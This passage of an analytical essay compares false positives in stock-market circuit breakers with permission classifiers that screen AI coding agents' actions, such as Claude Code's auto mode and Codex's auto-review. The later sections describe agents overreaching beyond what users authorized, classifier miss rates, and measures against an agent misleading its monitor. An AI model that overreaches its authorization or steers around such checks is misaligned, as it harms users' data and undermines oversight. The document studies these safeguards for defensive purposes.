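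2. It sets a band above and below the reference price. For securities over $3, the band is 5% for large companies and most actively traded funds, and 10% for nearly everything else. Cheaper securities have wider bands, and the 5% band doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day.
3. Nobody may trade outside the bands. If the lowest offer to sell falls to the lower band, or the highest bid rises to the upper one, the security enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds.
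4. If traders fill or cancel all the orders at the band within that time, trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the security pauses it for at least five minutes.

For a large company's stock with a reference price of $25, the bands are 5% below and above that price, at $23.75 and $26.25. Suppose bad news cuts the stock's value to $22. Sellers can't offer it below $23.75, and nobody wants to pay that much, so after 15 seconds the exchange pauses trading. If an auction then reopens the stock at $22, the new bands are $20.90 and $23.10.

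Because the reference price follows the market, the bands limit how fast a price can move. If a price falls steadily by r percent a minute, its five-minute average is roughly the price two and a half minutes ago, so the stock trades about 2.5 × r percent below its reference price. It reaches a 5% band when r is about 2. A stock that loses 1% a minute for half an hour can avoid a pause, while one that drops 6% in a few seconds and then holds steady probably can't.

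The 15-second wait keeps most brief disturbances from triggering a pause. In 2025, securities entered a limit state 97,195 times, but exchanges declared only 10,763 pauses, about one for every nine limit states. Waiting helps the fighter jets' ground-collision system in the same way.

### What counts as a false positive

Price bands measure how fast a price moves, as a proxy for the danger that investors will trade at a badly wrong price. A pause is useful if a typing error or a temporary shortage of buyers moved the price. It is a false positive if real information moved the price, or if the pause kept a wrong price from correcting.

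A pause usually does little harm when a price is moving on real news. The stock in the example reaches $22 five minutes late, and the auction may give slower investors a fairer price than rushed trading would have. The exchanges expected such cases, and the LULD Plan Participants' *Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* says that the pauses are there "to accommodate more fundamental price moves". A pause does much more harm when traders need one security's price to value another.

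Nobody routinely measures how many pauses are mistaken. The LULD Plan Operating Committee reports that pauses rose by 22.5% from 2024 to 2025 and sees no need to recalibrate the bands, but it doesn't separate useful pauses from mistaken ones. Researchers could check whether each price soon returned to its earlier level, which would suggest that the move was temporary. But they couldn't easily tell whether the pause had caused the return or delayed it.

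### The morning of 24 August 2015

The bands had their first test in a market-wide sell-off on Monday 24 August 2015, after steep falls in Asian markets. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the opening pages of the research note on the sell-off by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. According to the note, SPY, a heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened at 9:30 a.m. 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price.

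Many other funds fell much further. These exchange-traded products hold a basket of stocks or other assets and trade on an exchange like a single stock, normally at a price close to the basket's value. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports that 19% of exchange-traded funds dropped by 20% or more. One financial adviser had placed orders to sell his clients' funds automatically if they fell 15%, but prices dropped so quickly that the clients lost about 30%. Most prices were back near their earlier levels by midday.

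Exchanges declared 1,278 pauses that day, compared with 39 on a typical day. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products and 220 were in other securities. About 80% of exchange-traded products never paused, while others paused repeatedly. Seventy-nine securities paused five or more times and accounted for 552 of the pauses, according to *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), a report for the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE).

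More than 60% of the pauses stopped trading in a security whose price was rising. These pauses are the most likely to be false positives, because most of the funds had fallen far below the value of their holdings and were recovering. At the time, the bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of trading as later in the morning. 88% of the upward pauses came after the bands narrowed at 9:45, so more than half of the day's pauses interrupted a rise under the narrower bands. A market maker (a firm that continually offers to buy and sell) described the quick fall and slower recovery as "elevator down" and "stairs up".

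An invented example shows how much the narrowing could slow a recovery. A fund worth $100 has fallen to $70, buyers want to return it to $100 at once, and each auction reopens trading at the price limit that triggered the pause. With 10% bands, the fund pauses three times on the way up, at $77, $84.70 and $93.17. With 5% bands, it pauses seven times, which takes at least 35 minutes instead of 15. Real auctions could move the price beyond the limit, so this is close to the worst case.

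Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, expected the regulator to reconsider whether the bands should treat rises and falls alike, since most investors worry only about falls. The case for an upper band is that buyers can also make costly mistakes and rising prices can overshoot. Widening the band only when a price is recovering from a recent fall would address both concerns, and Wilson and colleagues proposed something similar.

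### How one pause made other prices harder to judge

Market makers keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If the fund is cheaper than its stocks, they buy the fund and sell the stocks, which pushes the two prices together. They can do this only if they know what the stocks are worth and can trade them.

Suppose a fund holds equal amounts of 20 stocks, two of which have paused and could reopen up to 20% higher or lower. Those two make up a tenth of the fund, so its value is uncertain by up to 2% either way. Market makers often trade on gaps of a few hundredths of a percent, so they have good reason to stop trading the fund. The fund then has fewer buyers, its price falls further and it pauses too. Anyone using it to hedge another fund can no longer do so.

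Late openings had the same effect on a larger scale. The NYSE opens some stocks by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. Wilson and colleagues call the slow openings a secondary factor at most. They were writing for the NYSE, but some of their evidence is good. QQQ, a fund that holds only Nasdaq-listed stocks, also traded far below the value of its holdings until 9:37, although all of those stocks had opened at 9:30. And funds that hold foreign stocks trade smoothly every day while the foreign markets are closed.

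Market makers said in interviews that they had wanted to buy more during the plunge, but that safeguards held them back. Short-selling restrictions applied to more than 2,000 securities, which made hedging harder. Brokers' automatic risk limits blocked further orders until someone overrode them. Market makers also worried that an exchange would later cancel trades at extreme prices. For example, a firm that buys 100 shares at $96.00 and sells them at $96.10 makes $10. If the exchange cancels only the purchase and the price has risen to $103, the firm has to replace the shares it sold at that price and loses $690. Exchanges cancelled very few trades that day, but the firms couldn't have known that in advance.

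Some firms' own monitors probably blocked trades that would have been unusually profitable. The gap between a fund's price and the value of its holdings is normally tiny. When the firms' software found gaps many times larger, it likely treated them as faulty data and stopped trading until someone could confirm the prices. That would have been the right response on an ordinary day, but many of the gaps on 24 August were real, and buying the underpriced funds would have made money and helped stop the fall. Market makers have an interest in blaming the rules for their absence, and Wilson and colleagues don't estimate how many trades each safeguard prevented.

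### Which funds paused

In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) studied why some funds paused and others didn't. They found that 302 of 1,569 funds paused, or 19.2%. This count is lower than the 327 in the research note because they included only exchange-traded funds, not similar products such as exchange-traded notes. After dropping funds with special bands or missing data, they had 926 funds, 231 of which had paused.

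For each property, they sorted the funds into four equal groups and compared the highest group with the lowest.

| Property of the fund | Chance of pausing, highest group against lowest |
|---|---|
| Correlation with the S&P 500 over the previous 40 trading days | 21 times as high |
| Jump in trading volume that morning | 7 times as high |
| Drop in the number of shares on offer or sought at the open | 5 times as high |
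| Usual turnover (daily volume as a share of all the fund's shares) | a third as high |

Whether a fund's trading paused had no consistent relationship with its total value or its usual dollar volume, volatility or number of waiting orders. This weakens the case for sorting funds into 5% and 10% bands by their usual dollar volume. Pauses in a sell-off depended more on whether investors would use the fund to get out of the US stock market quickly.

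The correlation with the S&P 500 still predicted pauses after Gerig and Murphy accounted for the changes in volume and waiting orders, so something else was probably involved. A model using all four properties in the table perfectly separated 20 very similar funds into those that paused and those that didn't, but a model with four variables can often fit 20 cases by chance.

Gerig and Murphy use pauses only as a sign of extreme price moves, so their results don't show whether the pauses helped. In their data, 180 of the 231 funds first paused before 9:45, when the bands were still 10% or 20% wide, which means most funds' first pauses followed large moves. Many of these first pauses may have been justified, even if the later ones, as prices recovered, were not.

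### Retuning the price bands

Some pauses occurred because, when a security had no opening trade, the computer used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer as the first reference price. Suppose a little-traded fund closed at $50 on Friday, and on Monday morning the only orders are a bid at $20 and an offer at $60. The midpoint is $40, so a 20% band allows trades only between $32 and $48 and blocks the fund's normal price. The exchanges now use the previous day's closing price instead, which gives a band of $40 to $60. An analysis done before the change suggested the new rule could remove 80% to 90% of such spurious pauses.

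Reopening trading after a pause was a bigger problem. ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines*, an article from the fund industry's trade body, criticizes the exchanges for each having their own procedure. Some returned waiting orders to brokers, and others held them. NYSE Arca, which lists most exchange-traded products, used limits called collars to restrict how far an auction could move the price. Collars protected investors from typing errors, but The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports that they also left orders unfilled, which could then push the price straight into another pause.

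NYSE Arca widened its collars and began extending a pause automatically when buy and sell orders were badly out of balance. *SEC Moves to Amend Circuit Breaker Rules* (Pollackov, 2017) summarizes the common rules for all exchanges that the SEC approved in January 2017. No exchange may restart trading in a security before the exchange that lists it, so that orders gather in one place. An exchange may also calculate temporary bands if the official ones haven't arrived. On 24 August, trading had sometimes resumed a few milliseconds before the new bands arrived, and 4,059 trades took place outside them. Pollackov, an executive at a fund company, expected fewer repeat pauses under the new rules.

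The market-wide halts of March 2020 provided some evidence that longer, more flexible reopening auctions help. NYSE Arca and Cboe BZX extended their auctions when necessary, but Nasdaq did not. The MWCB Working Group found that products without the extension were more likely to pause again, both within five minutes and within half an hour of reopening. The exchanges list different products, which might explain part of the difference. Nasdaq has since adopted the extension.

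The exchanges also abolished the double-width bands at the start of the day. Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) records that both commenters who addressed the proposal supported it. Abolishing the wide bands was an unusual way to reduce false positives, because it made the monitor stricter. A fund can no longer fall while a 10% band applies and then have to recover within a 5% one, but trading in it can now pause after a smaller move at the open. Wilson and colleagues had warned that simply removing the wide bands could cause more pauses on volatile mornings.

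There is no good before-and-after comparison for the narrower opening bands, because they took effect on 24 February 2020, the day fears of the coronavirus began to drive prices down sharply. Any change in the number of pauses could be due to the pandemic. The long-run daily figures don't help much either. A typical day had 39 pauses in 2015, and the average was 35 in 2024 and 43 in 2025. Exchange-traded products accounted for fewer than two of those 43, though they made up 38% of all securities. They rarely pause on ordinary days, so only another severe sell-off could show whether their problems in 2015 would recur.

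The exchanges also asked the SEC to move nearly all exchange-traded products into the stricter group, whatever their trading volume. This would have halved the price bands for many less active products, from 10% to 5%. The SEC refused in an order published in the Federal Register (2024).

### Market-wide halts and thresholds that became outdated

A market-wide halt has a different purpose from a price band. In a 1998 review of the rules, the SEC's staff said that exchanges should stop all trading only if a fall is so steep that they might run out of buyers and be forced to close one by one, without coordination. By this standard, a halt can be useful even if the fall reflects real news, but it is a false positive if there are still plenty of buyers.

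The exchanges created the first market-wide rule in 1988, after the Dow lost 22.6% in one day the previous October. They set the triggers in index points, so each trigger represented a smaller percentage fall as the index rose.

| Date | First trigger | Highest trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points (12% of the Dow) | 400 points (19%) |
| January 1997 | 350 points (5.4%) | 550 points (8.5%) |
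| 27 October 1997 | 350 points (4.5%) | 550 points (about 7%) |
| April 1998 | 10% of the Dow | 30% |
| Since 2012 | 7% of the S&P 500 | 20% |

By January 1997 the original trigger of 250 points would have been a fall of less than 4%. The exchanges raised the triggers that month but kept them in points, and the Dow went on rising. On 27 October the index lost 350 points and trading stopped for half an hour. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the second trigger closed the market for the day.

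These two halts are the clearest false positives among the US market-wide halts. The SEC's staff noted that the Dow had fallen by as much as 4.5% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they found little evidence that buyers had been running out. The halts happened because the rule had become stricter every time the market rose, not because anyone made a mistake on the day. The Mayo Clinic's infection alert similarly stopped fitting hospital practice even though its programming hadn't changed.

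In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage triggers, which keep pace with the index. They set these high, at 10%, 20% and 30%, and the fall in the Flash Crash was slightly too small to reach the first. The current triggers are a compromise. Falls of 7% and 13% in the S&P 500 each stop trading for 15 minutes, but not after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

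China had a worse experience with closely spaced triggers. Its breaker, which took effect on 4 January 2016, halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. According to The Trade, it was triggered on its first day. It closed the market again on 7 January, within half an hour of the opening, and the regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Only two percentage points separated the triggers, so a trader who wanted to sell after the first halt had very little time before the second.

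A well-chosen percentage also depends on accurate data. On 24 August 2015, SPY fell by 7.8%, but the official S&P 500 index showed a fall of only 5.2%, so there was no market-wide halt. The index used Friday's closing prices for every stock that the NYSE hadn't yet opened. The error may have done no harm, because a 15-minute halt at 9:35 would have come just before prices recovered. The MWCB Working Group later considered using a traded product such as SPY as the trigger, but decided to keep the index because a brief shortage of buyers for one product could otherwise halt the entire market.

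### The four halts of March 2020

The 7% trigger applied for the first time in March 2020, when the coronavirus pandemic caused four halts in ten days.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed down by more than the 7% that had triggered the halt, so the falls were not brief errors like those of the Flash Crash. On 16 March, trading stopped one second after the market opened, before most S&P 500 stocks had completed their opening auctions.

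The exchanges and trading firms that reviewed the halts concluded that the system worked as intended. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Opening and reopening auctions together had about the same volume as ordinary opening auctions in January, so the halts didn't appear to drive buyers and sellers away. Smaller problems included a delay of about a minute in each halt at the main futures exchange, where staff had to halt trading by hand, and about 5,000 trades that options exchanges cancelled because they were made after the halts began.

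The MWCB Working Group also concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market, because prices fluctuated less from second to second after trading resumed. This is weak evidence that the three morning halts had a calming effect, since the first minutes of trading are normally the most volatile of the day and prices would probably have steadied by 10 a.m. without a halt.

The midday halt on 18 March avoids that problem, but it may not have been needed. From 12:50 to 12:55, just before the halt, traders were offering or seeking about as many shares at the best prices as in January for most kinds of security. By the standard the SEC's staff had applied to October 1997, this suggests buyers were not running out. But prices were fluctuating more than usual, and orders at the best price are only part of the market. The index fell further after trading resumed, then rallied before the close.

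The reviewers recommended keeping the triggers and the 15-minute halts. Their own organizations had written or traded under these rules, but they published data that outsiders can use to challenge their conclusions. The main change was to S&P 500 futures, which had reached their own 5% overnight limit before each of the three morning halts, leaving traders with less information about where stocks should open. The futures exchange widened that limit to 7%, and after a market-wide halt it now restarts trading five minutes before stocks do.

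### The magnet effect

Some critics argue that a market-wide trigger can cause the fall that sets it off, which is called the magnet effect. Suppose the index is down 6% and a trader needs to sell before the end of the day. If the fall reaches 7%, the trader will be unable to sell for at least 15 minutes, so selling now is safer. If many traders reason this way, their selling deepens the fall to 7%. Buyers may also hold back because they don't want to be left with stocks they can't resell. A halt caused this way would be a false positive produced by the monitor itself.

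In 2016, a subcommittee advising the SEC found the argument convincing enough to recommend raising the first trigger from 7% to 10%. It cited evidence from China that selling had intensified as the market approached the 7% limit. Market experts similarly thought that in October 1997 the small gap between the two triggers, and the prospect of closure for the day, might have encouraged selling after the first halt. There is also some support from 24 August 2015. Market makers told Wilson and colleagues that they had bought less that day partly because they feared a market-wide halt, although none occurred.

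The MWCB Working Group came to the opposite conclusion about the current 7% and 13% triggers. On 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07% and turned back before reaching 7%. On 16 March it fell to 12.18% below the previous close, less than a percentage point from the second trigger, and then turned back. On all four halt days the index kept falling after the first halt, which the reviewers took as a sign that prices were settling at a level unrelated to the triggers. The one reviewer who had also served on the 2016 subcommittee agreed that the new data showed no need for a 10% trigger.

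These observations are relevant, but they are a weak test of the theory. The magnet effect concerns how quickly prices fall as they approach a trigger, and their final level provides little evidence of that speed. Two near misses show that prices can approach a trigger without reaching it, but few supporters of the theory would deny this. On three of the four days, the index was down 7% within six minutes of the opening after heavy overnight selling, so there was hardly any approach to study.

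The evidence in favour is no stronger. Selling usually intensifies during a panic, whether or not a trigger is near, and investors also had bad news to react to after the 1997 and 2016 halts. We can't observe how 18 March 2020 would have gone without a halt, so a proper test would compare the last stretch before a trigger with equally steep falls when no trigger was near. But the S&P 500 has fallen 7% within a day only 16 times since 1962. Excluding the four halts of 2020 leaves 12 days for comparison, from decades with different rules and much slower trading.

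The effect is probably stronger for a trigger that closes the market for the day, because being unable to sell until the next day is much worse than waiting 15 minutes. Traders faced that threat in both China and October 1997. The US has never reached its 20% trigger, and the reviewers drew no conclusion about it. For now, wide gaps between triggers seem sensible because they give traders who missed the first halt some time before the next.

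### Halts and new rules in 2026

South Korea's market-wide circuit breaker has been triggered far more often than the American one. Falls of 8% and 15% each stop trading for 20 minutes, followed by a ten-minute auction, and a fall of 20% closes the market, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). On 28 July 2026, the main KOSPI index reached the 8% trigger as shares in the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix plunged. It kept falling after the halt and closed down 10.84%, according to Prokerala's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026).

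The next day the index fell by more than 8% again. The resulting halt was the exchange's eighth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports another halt on 6 November.

Eight halts in seven months suggest that a percentage threshold can become outdated too, because it adjusts to the level of an index but not to its volatility. A fall of 8% is extraordinary for an index that typically moves by 1% a day, but much less surprising for one that typically moves by 3%. The Korean halts may still have been useful, since these reports don't show whether buyers were running out. Korea has now had more halts in a single year than the US has had in the entire history of its rules, which could make the magnet effect easier to test.

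In the US, the newest rule covers overnight trading. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) allows price bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., with a planned start on 6 December 2026, as several exchanges prepare to trade 23 hours a day. The lower limit is 20% below the official close or the last trade as of 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper limit is 20% above whichever is higher. If a stock closes at $50 and its last trade as of 7:45 p.m. is at $54, it can trade overnight between $40 and $64.80. Using both prices leaves room for the stock to move on news that came out after the close.

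Two other features should limit false positives. Reaching an overnight band doesn't automatically pause trading, so investors can keep trading at prices inside it. The bands end at 4 a.m. because many companies publish their results between then and the opening, and limits based on the previous day's prices could block trades that reflect the new information. However, if an exchange decides to halt a stock overnight, the halt lasts until the session ends.

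The exchanges chose 20% because private overnight trading venues already used it, and they intend to replace it once they have collected data. As with the cooling controller's limits, data collected under the bands won't show whether the bands are too narrow. The exchanges could learn more by recording the orders the bands reject and checking how many of those prices proved reasonable when normal trading resumed in the morning.

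## Permission checks on coding agents

A coding agent, an AI program that writes software by editing files and running commands, can try another command within seconds of being blocked, while a trader can only wait for a trading halt to end. A mistaken block is therefore less disruptive than a mistaken halt, so developers can make the check stricter. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how often their checks block ordinary work.

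### Prompts that users nearly always approved

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Nearly half of command-line users had also written rules that let some commands run without a prompt.

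Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic points out that users rejected only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. That is weak evidence of carelessness, because people may reject a plan when they prefer a different design. Still, the pattern looks a lot like alert fatigue among clinicians, and users who switch the prompts off lose their protection altogether.

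### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, replaces most of the prompts with an automatic check. By November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. It sorts actions in three steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has approved in advance, unless the user's rule is so broad that it would let almost any program run.
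2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead too, because the user can review and undo them later.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier. This is a separate language model that allows or blocks the action.

People write the classifier's rules, and a model interprets them. The first version had more than twenty block rules in ordinary English, against actions such as destroying data, disabling logs or changing a live service. It also had a short list of exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already declares. The model checks an action against the block rules, then the exceptions, then what the user asked for.

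A model that checks permissions may give different answers to the same command, unlike fixed rules in code. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code's classifier judge the same 24 unauthorized actions three times. It allowed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

The rule about user intent treats whatever the agent chooses to do on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't permit the agent to delete a whole batch of them. Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations and tool outputs from the classifier's input, so that the agent can't lead the classifier into a bad decision. When the developers put that text back in, the classifier did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. But the removed text will often contain the reason an unusual action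 is correct.

### What the second stage gains and loses

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a single yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same information in the second stage, reasoning step by step before it decides. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
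|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

If nearly all of the 10,000 calls were harmless, the first stage wrongly flagged about 850 of them and the second stage cleared about 810 of those, leaving about 40. The second stage also let through more overreaching actions, raising the number missed from three or four to about nine out of 52. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

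Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often agents overreach. Suppose ten of every 10,000 actions overreach. The second stage then lets through about one more of those ten and prevents 810 wrong blocks, though about five in six of the remaining blocks would still be wrong. It is worth having if one overreaching action does less harm, on average, than 810 wrong blocks. That is probably true of most programming, but it may well be false for an agent that can reach a company's live database. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

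In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. The developers tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### Wrong blocks over a long task

Even a rate of 0.4% adds up over a long task. In 500 checked actions, the classifier would make 500 × 0.004 = 2 wrong blocks on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

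1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The first stage alone would make about 42 wrong blocks in the same task.

Real errors probably aren't independent. If the classifier doesn't recognize a company's internal server as trusted, it may block every attempt to use that server, so a few tasks would have many wrong blocks while most would have none. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode does useful work "without slowing legitimate tasks", but the figure doesn't separate correct blocks from wrong ones, so it supports neither part of that claim.

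### Refusals with a reason

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent can continue the task. Claude Code gives it a reason for the refusal and tells it to look for a safer way instead of trying to get around the block. In most sessions the reason is now just the name of the rule the action matched, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Anthropic's developers say a false positive therefore leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another route.

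The threshold for blocking is lower when an agent can retry quickly, just as it is for prescribing blocks when exceptions are fast. Suppose a missed danger takes 1,000 minutes to repair. If a wrong block ended a task that had been running for two hours, B would be 120 minutes and the classifier should block only when the chance of harm is above 120/1,120, or about 11%. If the agent recovers in one minute, the threshold falls to about 0.1%.

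After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code starts showing permission prompts again, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. In an unattended run, where nobody can answer a prompt, the first version stopped the run, but the current one blocks the action and lets the agent continue.

If wrong blocks were independent of each other, they would hardly ever trigger these limits. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, 20 wrong blocks take about 5,000 checked actions, and the chance that any three given actions are all wrongly blocked is about 1 in 16 million. When a session does reach a limit, either the agent is persisting with something it shouldn't do or the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. Anthropic says missing information is usually the cause.

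The user can also lift a block by approving the action in conversation, but the approval has to name what makes the action dangerous. Telling Claude Code "you can force-push" isn't enough, because force-pushing overwrites the shared history of a code branch and the user hasn't said which branch.

The estimate of one retry per false positive leaves out the quality of the second attempt. If the classifier blocks a good solution, the agent may finish the job with a worse one, and the log will still show a successful recovery. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports how the blocked actions compared with their replacements.

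*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how permission checks affect whole tasks. The test used 682 programming tasks in which the obvious approach does some damage, such as deleting data. An agent completed 57.4% of the tasks safely with no check and 44.0% under auto mode, but the two runs used different software to operate the agent, which could explain much of the gap. YoloFS offers a closer comparison because it was run inside Claude Code with the same agent. It never blocks anything but shows the agent which files each command changed, and the agent completed 54.1% of the tasks safely. Auto mode left fewer tasks with a harmful result (14.8% against 21.2%), so it seems to have prevented both some harm and some useful work. Both effects should be smaller on ordinary tasks, where the obvious approach is far less often harmful.

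### Testers against the classifier

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with people. A research firm hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if the tester had approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

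Testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so adding a human reviewer of this kind to auto mode would have stopped few additional commands. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the decline, but people who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

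The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at stake, but knowing that somebody was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The dangerous commands were also obvious, which probably helped the classifier. The study's biggest limitation for judging false positives is that it measured only misses, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

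Anthropic also re-examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes than those who didn't. Users chose their own mode in both comparisons, so the differences may partly reflect the kind of work they do or how keen they are on the product.

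### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI has published comparable data for its coding agent, Codex. Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it can edit the project's files but can't use the network. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent reviews the request. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this reviewer can read the output of the main agent's tools.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with 10,000 actions by agents used by OpenAI staff. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

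The reviewer approved 99.1% of a separate sample of requests that users had approved. If the users were always right, its false-positive rate was 0.9%. The true rate was probably somewhat lower, because people who approve nearly everything will have approved a few dangerous requests too. The reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial examples of overreaching.

The denials come to only 0.07% of all actions, including those inside the sandbox. A user could expect this reviewer to deny four or five of every 500 actions it reviews, or about one in 1,400 of all actions. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 10,000 calls included the harmless ones that never reach the classifier, so its 0.4% can't be compared with either rate.

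A Codex user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then checks the action again with the user's approval as added context, and can still deny it, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests a stricter arrangement, in which a model decides what permissions a task needs and withholds the rest. A version using Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks, and one using an older model, RoBERTa-large, did so in 21%. These figures are percentages of tasks, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.4%, which is a percentage of individual actions.

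### Why the rate is much higher on ambiguous requests

Both companies measured false positives on their own employees' everyday work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on deliberately harder cases. It used 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out old files, in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, scope or level of risk was not.

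The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the full breakdown, based on labels by another Claude model that people then verified:

| | Allowed | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized actions | 89 | 22 | 19.8% |
| Unauthorized actions | 115 | 27 | 19.0% |

On these requests, auto mode was about as likely to block an authorized action as an unauthorized one. The classifier blocked 31.9% of the authorized actions it examined. The 19.8% figure is lower because many of the allowed actions were edits inside the project, which the classifier never examines.

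Ji and colleagues say that their results reflect a different workload and don't contradict Anthropic's. Most everyday commands, such as running a program's tests, are far from the limits of what the user has authorized, while every request in this test was close to them. The two results are compatible. If one in a hundred checked actions in ordinary work were as ambiguous as these, and the classifier wrongly blocked 31.9% of them, those actions alone would produce a false-positive rate of 0.32%, which is most of Anthropic's 0.4%.

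The classifier also blocked a larger share of authorized actions where mistakes would be more serious, 34.8% in high-risk settings compared with 9.2% in low-risk ones. A higher H justifies a lower threshold, so some of this difference is reasonable.

Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of three products and found that the errors came mainly from unstated rules. In one task, a user asked for old experiment files to be deleted. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but this limit wasn't in the request or in anything the agent had read. Of 143 unauthorized actions across the three products, 132 broke unstated rules like this one, which no classifier could have identified.

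The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating which files, jobs or branches the agent was allowed to touch, and reran the classifiers on the same actions.

| Product | False-positive rate, before and after | Miss rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42% → 2% | 67% → 8% |
| Codex | 10% → 3% | 92% → 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 29% → 2% | 80% → 20% |

The extra sentence reduced both kinds of error, though the improvement in Codex's false-positive rate could be due to chance. When the agents repeated the tasks with the sentence included, they attempted no unauthorized actions in 384 runs, and the share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%.

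These gains are close to the best case, because the researchers took the sentences from the answer key. Real users will forget some restrictions and get others wrong. Readers also can't use the table to rank the products, because each classifier judged its own agent's actions. In the original runs, Claude Code's classifier blocked 19 of 52 authorized actions, or 37%. On a second set of tasks, involving banking and messaging, the three products wrongly blocked about 12%, 0.7% and 13%.

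A more capable model did not make up for the missing sentence. With stronger classifiers, Codex and Qwen Code missed as many unauthorized actions as before, or slightly more. Claude Code missed one of 24 instead of ten, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in all 197 of its second-stage calls. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so the lower miss rate came with a rise in false positives on the second set of tasks, from 23 of 224 to 134.

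### Judging a command by its effects

Even a complete permission request doesn't show what a command will do. The command `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but each project defines it separately, and one project's version might delete the source code. A classifier that reads only the command can't distinguish between these cases.

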